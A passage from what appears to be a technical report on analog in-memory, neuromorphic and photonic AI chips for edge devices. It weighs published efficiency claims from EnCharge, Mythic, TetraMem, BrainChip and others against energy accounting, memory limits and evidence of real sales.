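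If the work moved to the array accounts for 50% of a device's energy use, even a perfect array could only double the device's efficiency. In most of the table, this share affects the device's efficiency more than the quality of the array does.

How much of a device's energy an analog array can save depends on whether it also avoids moving the weights. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) estimates that the logic for one digital multiply-accumulate takes 0.1 to 5 picojoules, while a whole GPU-class system uses 10 to 100 picojoules per operation. On those figures, arithmetic is at most about half of the system's energy use and usually much less, so an analog chip that only made arithmetic more efficient would gain little.

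*Computing at the Edge Enabled by Indoor Photovoltaics and Ferroelectrics* (2026) warns that some published efficiency figures leave out even the data converters. This omission can be large. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) cites an analysis of an analog design called ISAAC in which converters and other supporting circuits used roughly half of each tile's energy. Outside the tile, chips also need buffers to hold intermediate results and wiring to move them. These dominated both time and energy in a simulation of a complete system running a small image classifier, reported in *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026).

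Research connected with EnCharge AI, a US analog chip company, shows that the efficiency advantage of an analog array shrinks in a complete accelerator. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) compares an array that adds up charge on tiny capacitors with a digital multiplier of the same manufacturing generation. At 8 bits, the array reaches about 127.5 TOPS per watt and the digital circuit 5.13, a 25-fold difference. *SMART-AIMC* (Chen, Stouraiti and Verma, 2026) models a complete accelerator using measurements of what appears to be the same array. That accelerator is about seven times as efficient as an 8-bit digital version, at 16.93 TOPS per watt against 2.42.

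Converters cause much of this drop. A column in the design adds 512 products. The largest possible total grows in proportion to the number of products, but a typical total grows only with its square root, because positive and negative products mostly cancel. A typical total therefore fills about 1/23 as much of the converter's range as a single product would, which wastes about 4.5 bits of resolution. The design also splits each 8-bit multiplication into four 4-bit ones, and each needs its own conversion.

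Chen and colleagues' method uses 12-bit conversions for the most sensitive parts of the model and 9-bit conversions for the rest. With 12-bit conversions for 80% of the work, the language model LLaMA-2-7B averaged 65.8% on seven tests of reasoning and question answering, compared with 66.6% for the digital version. Using fewer 12-bit conversions raised the efficiency advantage to 9.4-fold but cut the score to 59.9%.

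The sevenfold figure covers only the layers with fixed weights and the data movement they cause. It leaves out attention, the step in which a language model compares tokens with one another, because both sets of numbers being multiplied there change with every input. If the fixed-weight layers used 80% of the energy, a sevenfold improvement in them would make the whole model about 3.2 times as efficient. The digital baseline is also conservative, since Chen and colleagues note that leading digital chips now use 4-bit arithmetic. Verma is EnCharge's chief executive, so the estimate is probably not too pessimistic.

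Nadalini and colleagues measured their chip and used the results to model a larger version running one layer of SmolLM-135M, a language model with 135 million weights. The analog array sped up multiplication by fixed weights about 60-fold, and a digital unit sped up the nonlinear functions about 14-fold. But the whole layer ran only about 2.5 times faster when reading a prompt, with a similar energy saving. These speedups imply that the accelerated steps took only 61% to 65% of the original time.

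The gain was larger during text generation. Time per token fell 3.3-fold and energy per token 10.5-fold, because the baseline fetched the weights from a separate memory chip for each token and the analog version did not. This is a strong result for the whole layer, but part of the saving comes from keeping weights on the chip, which digital chips such as Hailo-8 and NorthPole also do. The baseline ran on MEGATRON's own programmable digital cores, so a dedicated digital accelerator would have narrowed the gap.

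### The EnCharge EN100

EnCharge grew out of Verma's laboratory at Princeton University. In May 2025 it announced its first product, the EN100, an analog in-memory chip for laptops, workstations and edge systems. Its arrays use the capacitor method described above. This method is less noisy than storing weights as conductances because a capacitor's value depends mainly on its shape, which factories control precisely. The basic version is a card the size of a laptop's storage drive. A larger card for workstations holds four chips and offers about 1,000 TOPS at 40 watts.

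The small card is rated at 200 TOPS at 8.25 watts, or about 24 TOPS per watt. Verma cites 150 TOPS per watt for matrix multiplication in published analog chips, which he calls 15 to 30 times better than digital. Peddie compares the two figures and attributes the difference to data movement, memory and control. EnCharge AI's product page, *EN100*, lists up to 40 TOPS per watt at 8 bits for the chip's processing cores.

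At 150 TOPS per watt, the arrays would need 1.3 watts to deliver 200 TOPS. Cores at 40 TOPS per watt would need 5 watts, leaving 3.25 of the card's 8.25 watts for everything else. The arrays would then use only about 16% of the power, so making them infinitely efficient would improve the card's efficiency by less than a fifth. These estimates are rough because the 150 figure may not apply to the EN100 and 8.25 watts is the card's upper limit.

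Memory is a tighter limit for language models. The EN100 has 32 gigabytes of memory and can read from it at up to 68 gigabytes per second, slightly slower than the phone in Patel and Singh's example. By Peddie's calculation, that limits a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights to about 10 tokens per second if the weights come from that memory. The multiplications for one token take about 14 billion operations, so at 200 TOPS the arrays could handle more than 14,000 tokens per second. At 10 tokens per second, they would be idle more than 99.9% of the time. Peddie finds a similar limit for the four-chip card, about 8 tokens per second for a model with 70 billion 4-bit weights.

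Energy use depends on memory in the same way. Nadalini and colleagues assume that reading the kind of low-power memory used in phones takes 5 picojoules per bit. At that rate, reading the model's 7 gigabytes of weights for one token takes about 0.28 joules. The digital multiplier in *IMC-CLINIC* would need about 0.0027 joules for the arithmetic, so *s* is about 0.01. Replacing that multiplier with even a perfect analog array would save about 1% of the energy.

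The result is very different for a long prompt, because the chip can load each layer's weights once and use them for every token. With 2,048 tokens, the memory energy per token falls to about 0.00014 joules, and *s* rises to about 0.95. The real share would be lower, because this estimate leaves out attention, traffic within the chip and the energy of writing weights into the arrays. But the estimate explains why analog chips can look either excellent or almost useless on the same model. Chen and colleagues' sevenfold gain comes from the favourable case, a prompt of 2,048 tokens. Image models are often favourable too, because they apply the same small set of weights at many positions in a picture.

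EnCharge has not published enough to settle how the EN100 performs in practice. The company claims up to about 20 times better performance per watt than competing products, but its announcement does not name the workloads. Peddie found no price, shipment date, sales figures, named customers or benchmarks, and no statement of the data type behind the 200 TOPS rating. The 8-bit label on the product page applies to the 40 TOPS per watt figure, although the two figures are consistent. The first round of the company's early-access programme is full and it has announced a second, but Peddie considers the chip not yet in volume production. EnCharge makes the chip on a 16-nanometre process, so it gives little support to the argument about old, cheap factories. The choice of process also matters under export rules.

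### Keeping the weights in place, and using analog only when it helps

One way around the memory limit is to hold the whole model in analog arrays so that the weights never move. Ren, Zhao and Yang (2026) simulated this in *Scaling Up Analog CIM* for Gemma-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. The simulated design needed 1,232 separate pieces of silicon, or dies. Inputs and partial results still had to travel between dies, and the links became congested.

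Ren and colleagues' software searches for a better way to assign parts of the model to dies. For reading a prompt, the best assignment cut communication time by 23.3% and total time by 18.6% compared with the strongest alternative. If nothing else changed, communication must have taken about 80% of the alternative's total time, so better arrays would make little difference here too.

The energy estimate is much more favourable, at about 11.5 joules for a complete request against about 1,900 joules reported for a Jetson AGX Thor, Nvidia's top edge module. The ratio of 166 is probably too high, because the analog figure comes from a simulation and counts only the energy of active circuits, whereas more than 1,200 dies would also leak power when idle. Even if the estimate is right, a system of this size would not fit in a phone or a drone. Keeping all the weights in place is more practical for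 models with a few million weights, which are common in sensors and cameras.

Another approach is to let the analog chip answer only the inputs it handles reliably. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden (2026) simulated this in *RACE-AIMC* with a small network that sorts pictures into ten categories. They modelled six analog accelerators with different levels of noise and faults. The method works as follows:

1. It compares each accelerator's outputs with those of an ideal digital version on 3,000 pictures and subtracts any consistent bias.
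2. With another 2,000 pictures, it finds how confident each accelerator must be before its answers are reliable enough. Confidence is the gap between the scores of the two most likely categories.
3. It selects the accelerator that answers the most pictures per unit of energy, and checks its error rate on 5,000 new pictures.
4. In use, that accelerator answers when its confidence is high enough. Otherwise, a digital circuit does the work.

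The chosen accelerator handled about 71% of the pictures, with an error rate below the 10% limit in all five runs. With the digital circuit handling the rest, overall accuracy was 81.4%, the same as for a fully digital system. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden assume that each use of the digital circuit takes 4 microjoules. The combined system averaged 2 microjoules per picture, so it would use about half the energy of an all-digital one. Their reported 69% energy saving is relative to running all six analog accelerators on every picture, which a designer would have little reason to do.

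That saving covers only the network's last two layers. The earlier layers run digitally in every version, and the comparison excludes their energy, so the formula above would give a smaller gain for a whole device. The result also depends on having one good chip. When the simulation removed the three best accelerators, the share of pictures answered in analog fell to about 6%. A manufacturer would need to prevent that kind of variation or accept that some units would mostly use their digital circuits.

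### Digital chips for the same devices

Analog chips also have to beat digital chips that designers built for the same power limits. Some of these borrow the main idea of analog in-memory computing without the analog part. Axelera's Metis does arithmetic next to its memory cells with ordinary digital logic, which avoids noise, drift and data converters. Moyer, in *Axelera Offers 210 TOPS For The Edge*, puts its typical power below 10 watts and the price of a module below $600. The makers' ratings that Baltieri and Peruzzi list suggest that the EN100's lead over such chips is modest:

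| Chip | Type | Peak TOPS | Power | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCharge EN100 | Analog | 200 | 8.25 W | 24 |
| Axelera Metis | Digital | 214 | 8–15 W | 14–27 |
| Hailo-8 | Digital | 26 | 2.5 W | 10 |
| EdgeCortix Sakura II | Digital | 60 | 8 W | 7.5 |

By these ratings, the EN100 is about three times as efficient as Sakura II and possibly no more efficient than Metis. The comparison is rough because some power figures are typical values and others are limits, but it does not support a 20-fold advantage.

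Digital chips are also improving and attracting investment. Dotson reports that SiMa.ai raised $150 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $1.45 billion and plans new hardware with 1,000 TOPS for the first half of 2028. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor already reaches 2,000 TOPS in a 4-bit format, but it uses more power than many small machines can supply.

Ambiq competes at the other end of the range, in watches, rings and medical patches. It runs transistors at far lower voltages than usual, sometimes below the point at which they would normally switch on. The energy needed to switch a digital circuit falls with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy to about a quarter. But the circuits also become extremely sensitive to temperature and manufacturing variation. Hanson describes a neural network processor that performs hundreds of MACs per cycle at 100 megahertz,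 or tens of billions of operations per second. Makers of smartwatches and fitness bands began buying Ambiq's chips about a decade ago, when these devices started using machine learning to track heart rate and sleep. A company selling analog chips for wearables would have to replace a supplier whose chips already meet the power limit.

Independent measurements are a better guide than ratings, and they exist mainly for digital chips. Renney and colleagues ran small language models on several boards and measured the power of each whole system, including what it draws when idle. These are their results for a version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights:

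| Hardware | Rated TOPS | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5Stack module with AX630C chip | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.57 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 40 (4-bit) | 6.3 | 0.88 |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, using its GPU | 67 | 9.1 | 1.17 |

The Jetson has 21 times the rated TOPS of the M5Stack module, but it was only 3.6 times as fast and used twice as much energy per token. Software and model choice also mattered a lot. The Hailo-10H produced only 1.5 tokens per second with another Qwen-based model of the same size. EnCharge has not published a comparable measurement for the EN100.

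## What have analog and neuromorphic chips achieved in real products?

EnCharge is typical of its field in announcing a chip long before publishing much evidence about it. Judging whether analog and neuromorphic chips have succeeded in small devices means separating what companies have promised from what customers have bought. The evidence falls into four grades:

- Laboratory result: a simulation, a test array or a research chip that mainly its makers use. IBM's HERMES and the MEGATRON test chip belong here.
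- Working silicon: a complete chip that runs, and that outside developers can test or should soon be able to.
- Announced product: a chip that a company offers or promises to customers, without evidence of large sales.
- Product shipped in volume: a mass-produced chip inside goods on general sale, or one with large reported sales.

A company can announce a product before it has a working chip, so an announced product is sometimes less advanced than working silicon.

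### Mythic's flash-based chips

Mythic, the Californian company behind the 25-TOPS processor mentioned earlier, stores weights in flash, the memory that keeps a phone's photos when the power is off. A flash cell is a transistor with a small insulated layer that traps electrons. The more electrons it traps, the less current flows through the transistor, so the chip can set a weight by trapping a precise amount of charge.

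In May 2021, Mythic announced a $70 million funding round that brought its total to $165.2 million, and said the money would speed up mass production (Mythic, 2021). It launched the M1076 processor a month later, but by November 2022 it had run out of cash. *Mythic strapped for cash* (Manners, 2022) quotes the company's vice-president of engineering, Ty Garibay, who wrote that this happened "before we could get to revenue".

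Investors rescued Mythic with $13 million in 2023. The company then expected its next chips, the M2000 series, to be close to production in 2024. It now plans the next generation for 2027. In December 2025, under a new chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, Mythic (2025) announced another $125 million from investors including Honda and Lockheed Martin.

Mythic's current chip, the M1, has the same main specifications as the 2021 processor. Mythic rates it at 25 TOPS and 3 to 4 watts, or about 6 to 8 TOPS per watt, and says customers already have it. According to IEEE's *Feed Your Mind*, a talk announcement, the M1076 holds 79.69 million 8-bit weights and has 19,456 output converters, one for every 4,096 weights. The chip could store three copies of ResNet-50, but a language model with 8 billion weights would need about 100 chips.

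The M1 no longer leads in TOPS per watt, because the digital Hailo-8 and Metis both have higher ratings. Its ratings once looked excellent. All About Circuits compared the M1076 with Nvidia's Xavier, which delivers 32 TOPS at 30 watts, or about 1 TOPS per watt. Mythic has published no shipment figures, so the M1 counts as an announced product.

### Where Mythic's 100-fold claim comes from

Mythic mainly advertises a much higher figure, 120 TOPS per watt, which it describes as 100 times better than the best GPUs. Its 2025 announcement also says that one multiply-accumulate (MAC) takes 17 femtojoules. A MAC counts as two operations, so this works out to about 118 TOPS per watt. The advertised figure is therefore almost exactly what the chip would achieve if only the MACs used energy. It is 21 times the H100's rating of 5.65 TOPS per watt, and Mythic reaches 100 times by including the GPU's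 memory transfers.

Analog arrays cannot run a whole model, so the rest of the chip matters too. In an interview in *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026), Ozcelik says that matrix multiplication is "95% of the problem" and that digital hardware has to handle the other 5% without losing the energy savings. If 95% of the energy went on matrix multiplication, an analog array that used no energy would make the system 20 times as efficient. Making it 100 times as efficient would also require cutting the digital part's energy use to a fifth.

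That is why Mythic bought Videantis, a German company of about 20 people that designs programmable digital processors. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), which advised Mythic, reports that the deal closed after German regulators cleared it under foreign investment rules. Mythic (2026) announced the acquisition in May and dates it to January 2026. Videantis also brought software for running image and language models, which Mythic needs because developers expect to use familiar tools.

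Videantis has a sales record that analog companies lack. Its managing director, Carsten Reuter, told Harold that its design for a rear-view camera is in more than 30 million cars. The camera can trigger emergency braking and uses less than 1 watt. Mythic's *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* now cites these cars as proof that its automotive platform operates at scale, but the cars use Videantis's digital design, so they are not evidence of how well analog computing works on the road.

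### Mythic's next chips

The first joint product, Vanguard, has been announced for 2027. Mythic's *Analog Era, Scaled Up* describes two pieces of silicon in one package, an analog die with 30 million memory cells made on a 28-nanometre flash process and a digital die made on a 5-nanometre process. Vanguard still needs an advanced factory for its digital die, although analog chips were supposed to let companies avoid such factories.

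With one weight per cell, a language model with 8 billion weights would need about 270 analog dies, and the trillion-weight models Mythic also talks about would need more than 33,000. Vanguard could still suit cameras and robots, whose models are much smaller.

Mythic will license the memory cell for its next chips from Microchip, an American chip maker. Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026) says the cell can hold up to 8 bits, keep them for ten years and survive 100,000 write cycles. That endurance suits inference, which rarely rewrites the weights, much better than training. Microchip also says that 150 billion units containing its flash technology have shipped. This is good evidence that factories can make the cells, but not that the cells compute well, because most of those units only store code and data.

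Converge Digest's *Honda and Mythic to Co-Develop Analog AI SoC* reports that the two companies aim to test a chip in vehicles in the late 2020s and start production in the early 2030s. They are targeting more than 100,000 TOPS, which at 120 TOPS per watt would take over 800 watts, roughly what a data-centre GPU uses.

### Analog chips in earbuds

Analog and neuromorphic chips have had their clearest commercial success in earbuds. An earbud battery typically holds about 0.2 watt-hours, so for it to last eight hours, everything in the earbud, including the radio and the speaker, has to run on about 25 milliwatts. Mythic's M1 would empty the battery in about four minutes. The jobs, such as removing background noise from a voice, are also very repetitive, and the models are small. Small hardware errors make the sound slightly worse, which is usually acceptable.

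Witmem, a Beijing company founded in 2017, began mass-producing the WTM2101, an in-memory computing chip, in 2022. In early 2023, Gabby Chen of the trade outlet JW Insights reported that manufacturers were using it in wireless earphones, wearables and smart-home devices, and that annual sales had reached one million, presumably of chips. Chen's *Chinese AI chip startup Witmem's computing-in-memory SoC chip* also mentions hearing aids. The chip uses Microchip's analog flash technology, and Microchip's *Computing-in-Memory Innovator Solves Speech Processing Challenges at the Edge* lists speech recognition, noise reduction and health monitoring among its uses.

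The WTM2101 therefore counts as a product shipped in volume, although the sales figure is almost four years old. Witmem also planned to launch a series for video, the WTM8, in 2023, and said these chips would have 500 to 600 times the computing power of its first product. A successful launch would have been evidence that analog chips can move from sound to images, but there is no comparable sales figure for the WTM8.

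The second example is Thus, a chip from the consumer electronics company Anker. Anker launched earbuds containing it in May 2026, and they were on sale by June. Anker's *Earbuds That Think* (2026) says the chip computes inside flash memory instead of moving data to a separate processor. This normally means adding up analog currents, so Thus is almost certainly an analog chip. *What Is ANKER Thus™?* (2026), from Anker's audio brand soundcore, says the chip combines signals from ten sensors to pick out the wearer's voice during calls.

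Anker's Thus chip also belongs among products shipped in volume because ordinary shoppers can buy it, though Anker has published no sales figures. soundcore says the advertised 150-fold increase in computing power is relative to Anker's previous earbud chip, in internal tests. It also limits its "world's first" claim to chips that compute in NOR flash, the type generally used for program code. Even that claim is doubtful, because Microchip's technology is a form of NOR flash and Witmem had a chip based on it in earphones four years earlier.

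Both chips use flash, which factories were already mass-producing before anyone tried to compute with it. They also place very light demands on it, since a model for cleaning up speech is tiny compared with even a small language model.

### Chips that listen for a signal

Some analog chips, such as Aspinity's AML100, are designed to stay on all day and wake a larger processor when they detect an event like a spoken command or an odd vibration in a machine. The main processor can then stay off most of the time. Moyer's *Aspinity Tackles Analog Variability* reports that the company had raised only $19 million in total and was still explaining how it would overcome variations in manufacturing and temperature. These variations are a particular problem for outdoor sensors, which nobody will recalibrate.

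Ambient Scientific's GPX-10 does a similar job. TechInsights' *Ambient Scientific* puts its power at 120 milliwatts when everything is running and 80 microwatts when it is only listening for voice commands or faults. At the lower figure, a one-watt-hour battery would last about 17 months. TechInsights estimates that the chip performs only 0.3 billion operations per second in this mode, which comes to 3.75 TOPS per watt. That is less efficient than an H100, but an H100 cannot run on 80 microwatts, and for a device like this total power matters much more than efficiency at full speed.

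Ambient also claims that its design can run models at up to 32-bit precision. TechInsights is cautious about this claim because analog circuits suffer from errors that digital ones avoid. The thermal noise limit described earlier supports this caution, since a single 32-bit analog reading would need at least 0.9 joules. The chip must therefore either split the numbers into many smaller pieces or do this work digitally. Ambient's chip and the AML100 both count as announced products because neither company has reported large sales.

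### TetraMem's resistive memory chips

TetraMem, another Californian company, uses resistive memory, which stores a weight by changing the resistance of a thin layer of material. In May 2026 it announced that its MLX200 chip had come back from the factory and passed initial tests, and that it aimed to send out evaluation kits in the second half of the year. The company intends the chip for audio, wearables and always-on sensors.

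Synopsys' *Leveraging In-Memory Compute Technology to Run AI at the Edge* describes a compact 22-nanometre TetraMem chip with 4 megabytes of resistive memory. The chip suits voice and small vision models but is not meant for large language models.

The next chip, the MLX300, should hold much more. RRAM-Info's *Tetramem* gives a capacity of up to 64 million 4-bit weights and an efficiency target of 50 to 80 TOPS per watt or more. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, reports that TetraMem taped out the chip (sent the finished design to the factory) in October 2026. Until someone measures the manufactured chips, the MLX300 is an announced product with a target efficiency.

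The MLX300 can store 32 megabytes of weights. SmolLM-135M, one of the smallest language models in common use, has more than twice as many weights as the chip can hold. The chip could run a smaller model for a narrow task, or keep some weights in external memory, which would lose much of the benefit of analog computing.

TetraMem's laboratory results are more impressive than its products. In 2023 its researchers published a resistive memory cell with thousands of distinct conductance levels, enough for more than 10 bits. The MLX300 is specified with 4-bit weights, which need only 16 levels. This gap is common because engineers in a laboratory can take their time adjusting one cell, while a product has to set millions of cells quickly and keep them stable in a warm device. TetraMem has also moved to newer manufacturing processes, from 65 nanometres to 22 and now 12.

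### When event-driven computing saves energy

Neuromorphic chips have a different advantage. They save energy by calculating only when an input fires, so their efficiency depends on how many inputs fire. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an ordinary digital chip that calculates everything needs a million MACs. On a spiking chip, each input that fires triggers 1,000 small updates, one per output. If 2% of the inputs fire, the chip performs 20,000 updates.

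A spiking network usually needs several time steps to reach an answer, because a single spike carries very little information. Each update may also cost more than a MAC, since the chip has to route the spike, look up where it goes and change the state of the receiving neuron. The energy compared with an ordinary chip is roughly

ratio = *a* × *T* × *c*,

where *a* is the share of inputs that fire in each step, *T* is the number of steps and *c* is the energy of one update divided by the energy of one MAC. With *a* = 2%, *T* = 10 and *c* = 5, the ratio is 1 and the spiking chip saves nothing. If only 0.2% of the inputs fire, it uses a tenth of the energy. If 20% fire, it uses ten times as much.

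Makers of neuromorphic chips concentrate on sensors, whose input often changes little. A normal camera with 128 by 128 pixels sends about 490,000 values per second at 30 frames per second, even when watching an empty room. An event camera sends a signal only when a pixel's brightness changes, so an empty room produces almost nothing to process. This advantage would disappear on a moving drone, because nearly every pixel would keep changing.

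Large language models are a bad fit for neuromorphic chips. Peddie explains that attention needs large, dense sets of numbers at high precision, while spiking chips depend on most values being zero. Peddie says no neuromorphic chip runs models like GPT or Llama efficiently. Conventional hardware can also avoid some unnecessary computation, since many digital accelerators skip zeros and a cheap motion detector can keep a processor asleep until someone enters the room. A fair test of a neuromorphic chip would compare it with one of these instead of a processor that runs continuously.

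### The neuromorphic record

Intel's Loihi is the best-known line of neuromorphic chips, but it is a research platform. Intel introduced the first chip in 2017 and Loihi 2 in 2021, and it shares them with universities and laboratories instead of selling them to device makers. Intel delivered its largest neuromorphic system, Hala Point, to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. The system contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and draws up to 2,600 watts, which is too much for an edge device.

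BrainChip, an Australian-listed company, has gone further commercially. It sells Akida chips on development boards and licenses the design to other chip makers. Peddie notes that Akida aims to use less than a milliwatt for jobs such as recognising keywords and gestures. Its real competitors are small digital processors such as Ambiq's, which are already used in wearables. Peddie compares it with GPUs, which can't match its energy use for these jobs but wouldn't be used in devices such as hearing aids. BrainChip reported revenue of less than half a million US dollars for 2024, which rules out large sales that year, so Akida counts as an announced product.

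The Dutch company Innatera introduced its Pulsar chip for sensors and wearables in May 2025, but so far it remains an announced product. Innatera says the chip uses about 0.6 milliwatts to detect people with radar and 0.4 milliwatts to recognise types of background sound. Pulsar also includes a conventional neural network accelerator, so customers can use it without using the spiking circuits. Future sales would therefore not necessarily show that spiking computation had succeeded.

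SynSense, which grew out of research in Zurich, combines an event camera and a spiking processor on one chip called Speck. Its designers measured 0.42 milliwatts for the processor at rest and as little as 0.70 milliwatts in real-time use. At 0.70 milliwatts, a one-watt-hour battery would last about two months. These are good measurements from a real chip, but although SynSense offers Speck to developers, it has not reported large sales either, so Speck also counts as an announced product.

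The German company SpiNNcloud sells SpiNNaker2, a chip developed by the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester. Each chip contains 152 small conventional processor cores and a network that carries spikes between them. SpiNNcloud joins many chips into large machines, and its early customers are research institutions such as Sandia that simulate brains or study new algorithms. SpiNNaker2 is an announced product with a few large customers, and it entered the market through computing centres instead of small devices.

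### What NeuroBench measures

Figures for these chips have been difficult to compare. Kashif and colleagues note that developers used different measures, such as synaptic operations per second, joules per inference or spikes per neuron, and often chose tasks that favoured their own hardware. Synaptic operations per second is an especially unhelpful measure because a badly designed network that fires twice as many spikes to get the same answer appears to do twice as much work.

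NeuroBench, which a group of universities and companies proposed in 2023, is an attempt to fix this. Kashif and colleagues describe three layers:

1. The tasks include ordinary image classification, recognising gestures from an event camera, predicting signals over time and continual learning.
2. The models can be spiking networks or conventional networks that developers have converted, so the benchmark does not assume that spikes are better.
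3. The platforms include neuromorphic chips, GPUs and ordinary processors. Each result has to state the delay, power, energy per sample and use of resources alongside accuracy.

The second layer matters because it separates the benefit of a better algorithm from the benefit of a better chip. If a spiking network uses less energy than a conventional one on the same processor, the algorithm accounts for the saving.

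NeuroBench has few measured comparisons so far, and they cover small problems. In one, SynSense's Xylo audio chip used far less energy than an Arduino microcontroller board to recognise background sounds. The task suits an edge chip, but a general-purpose microcontroller is a weak baseline. A low-power chip with its own neural network accelerator would be a better test.

Another benchmark uses optimisation puzzles, in which a computer must choose the best combination of yes-or-no decisions. Intel researchers found Loihi 2 up to 37 times as energy-efficient on these puzzles as two standard methods on an ordinary processor. The puzzles are not neural networks, so the result provides little evidence of how well the chip runs trained models.

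### Edge-first success or edge-first intention?

The power and efficiency figures below come mostly from the makers. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Chip | Family | Grade | Power or efficiency | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witmem WTM2101 | Analog | Shipped in volume | — | Speech in earbuds and hearing aids |
| Anker Thus | Analog | Shipped in volume | — | Voice calls in earbuds |
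| Mythic M1 | Analog | Announced product | 3–4 W | Object detection, video |
| Mythic Vanguard | Analog | Announced product, due 2027 | 120 TOPS per watt claimed | Vision, language models |
| EnCharge EN100 | Analog | Announced product | 8.25 W | Laptops, workstations |
| TetraMem MLX300 | Analog | Announced product, taped out | 50–80 TOPS per watt targeted | Audio, vision, small language models |
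| Ambient GPX-10 | Analog | Announced product | 80 µW–120 mW | Voice commands, fault detection |
| Aspinity AML100 | Analog | Announced product | — | Waking a larger processor |
| BrainChip Akida | Neuromorphic | Announced product | Under 1 mW targeted | Keywords, gestures |
| Innatera Pulsar | Neuromorphic | Announced product | 0.4–0.6 mW | Radar and sound sensing |
| SynSense Speck | Neuromorphic | Announced product | 0.42–0.70 mW | Event-based vision |
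| SpiNNaker2 | Neuromorphic | Announced product | — | Brain simulation, research |
| TetraMem MLX200 | Analog | Working silicon | — | Audio, wearables |
| Intel Loihi 2 | Neuromorphic | Working silicon | About 2 W | Research |
| IBM HERMES | Analog | Laboratory result | 2.5–9.8 TOPS per watt | Research |

The record mainly shows that chipmakers intend to start with edge devices, but only two of these 15 chips have shipped in volume. Both clean up or recognise sound in very small devices, and neither is neuromorphic. Low-power analog inference has a market in earbuds, but there is no good evidence yet of large sales in cameras, robots, cars or laptops.

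Some successes could be missing from this list, because defence contractors rarely publish what they buy and sensor makers have little reason to name the chips inside their products. Large hidden sales still seem unlikely, because start-ups that need investors usually advertise their customers, and Mythic had to cite cars that use Videantis's digital technology to show that it operates at scale.

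Even the intention to start at the edge has become less clear. Mythic began with cameras and drones, but its 2025 fundraising announcement lists data centres first among its target industries, and Vanguard is meant to run language models as well as vision. The change makes commercial sense because data-centre operators spend far more on chips than doorbell makers do. It also means a company could win little of the edge market and still try to sell its next chip for servers.

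## Do photonic processors follow the same path?

Most photonic processors do not follow this path. Mythic began with small devices and later turned towards servers, but most photonic companies aimed at servers from the start. They had good reason to, because a photonic processor uses less energy per multiplication as its matrices get larger, and the largest matrices belong to models that run in data centres. Photonics makes most sense in a small device when the input already arrives as light or radio waves, because the chip can then skip some of the steps that use the most energy.

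### How light multiplies a vector by a matrix

In the simplest designs, an input is the brightness of a beam and a weight is the fraction of the beam that a component lets through. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, describe a chip of this kind from the University of Heidelberg, Volkswagen and the Swiss company Enlightra. Take the small layer from the earlier sections again, with weights of 0.5 and −1 for the first output, 2 and 0.25 for the second, and inputs of 2 and 4. Such a chip would work roughly as follows:

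1. No component can let through more light than it receives, so the software halves every weight, giving 0.25 and −0.5, then 1 and 0.125.
2. Two modulators, which work like very fast dimmers, set a beam of one wavelength to 2 milliwatts and a beam of another wavelength to 4.
3. Each output receives a copy of both beams. For the second output, one component passes all of the first beam and another passes an eighth of the second. A photodiode, which turns light into current, receives 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 milliwatts.
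4. Brightness cannot be negative, so the light for a negative weight goes to a separate photodiode, and the circuit subtracts its current. The first output is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.
5. Amplifiers and data converters turn the currents into digital numbers, and the software doubles them to get −3 and 5.

Other designs set the weights differently. The interferometer meshes described earlier are the most flexible, according to *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), but they take up a lot of space. Ring filters are loops beside the main light path that remove one wavelength, and a voltage or a heater controls how much of it gets through. They are compact but sensitive to temperature. Components made of phase-change material switch slowly and wear out, but Liu and colleagues see promise in them for edge inference because they hold their weights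 without power.

The detector can also do the multiplying, as *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) proposes. A photodiode responds to the square of a light wave's amplitude. If one detector receives the sum of an input *x* and a weight *w*, and another receives their difference, then subtracting the two readings gives

(*x* + *w*)<sup>2</sup> − (*x* − *w*)<sup>2</sup> = 4*xw*.

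### Where the energy goes

Very little of the energy goes into the multiplication itself. *Monolithic Silicon‐Photonics Sign‐Sign Dot‐Product Circuits* (Chaudhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a test chip that multiplies one input by one weight 2 billion times per second. The chip used 19.8 milliwatts, of which the photodiodes and their amplifiers took 6, the heaters 5, the output converter 5 and the input and weight converters 3.1. The remaining 0.7 milliwatts was the laser light. The laser would use more than that, because lasers turn only part of their electricity into light.

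The nonlinear step between layers adds more conversions between light and electronics. Beams of light normally pass through each other without interacting, so it is hard to make one optical signal switch another. Meyer and colleagues' chip did 97.5% to 99% of the work in its two test networks with light, but a digital processor handled the nonlinear functions, so the system had to convert the signal to electronic form and back at every layer.

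### Why large matrices favour light

Multiplying a vector of *N* numbers by an *N* × *N* matrix takes *N* conversions on the way in and *N* on the way out. It performs *N*<sup>2</sup> MACs. If each conversion uses energy *E*, then

conversion energy per MAC = 2*NE* / *N*<sup>2</sup> = 2*E* / *N*.

The table uses an illustrative 1 picojoule per conversion.

| Matrix size *N* | Conversions | MACs | Conversion energy per MAC |
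|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 500 femtojoules |
| 64 | 128 | 4,096 | 31 femtojoules |
| 256 | 512 | 65,536 | 7.8 femtojoules |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 16.8 million | 0.5 femtojoules |

The H100's rating works out to about 350 femtojoules per MAC for the whole chip. The converters alone in a 4 × 4 photonic array would use more than that, while those in a 4,096 × 4,096 array would use almost nothing per MAC.

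The energy needed for a conversion depends heavily on precision. *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021) outlines a 4,096 × 4,096 system that works with 4 or 5 bits, and estimates that each output conversion would use only 42 femtojoules. Higher precision would raise that energy steeply, for the reasons given earlier for analog arrays.

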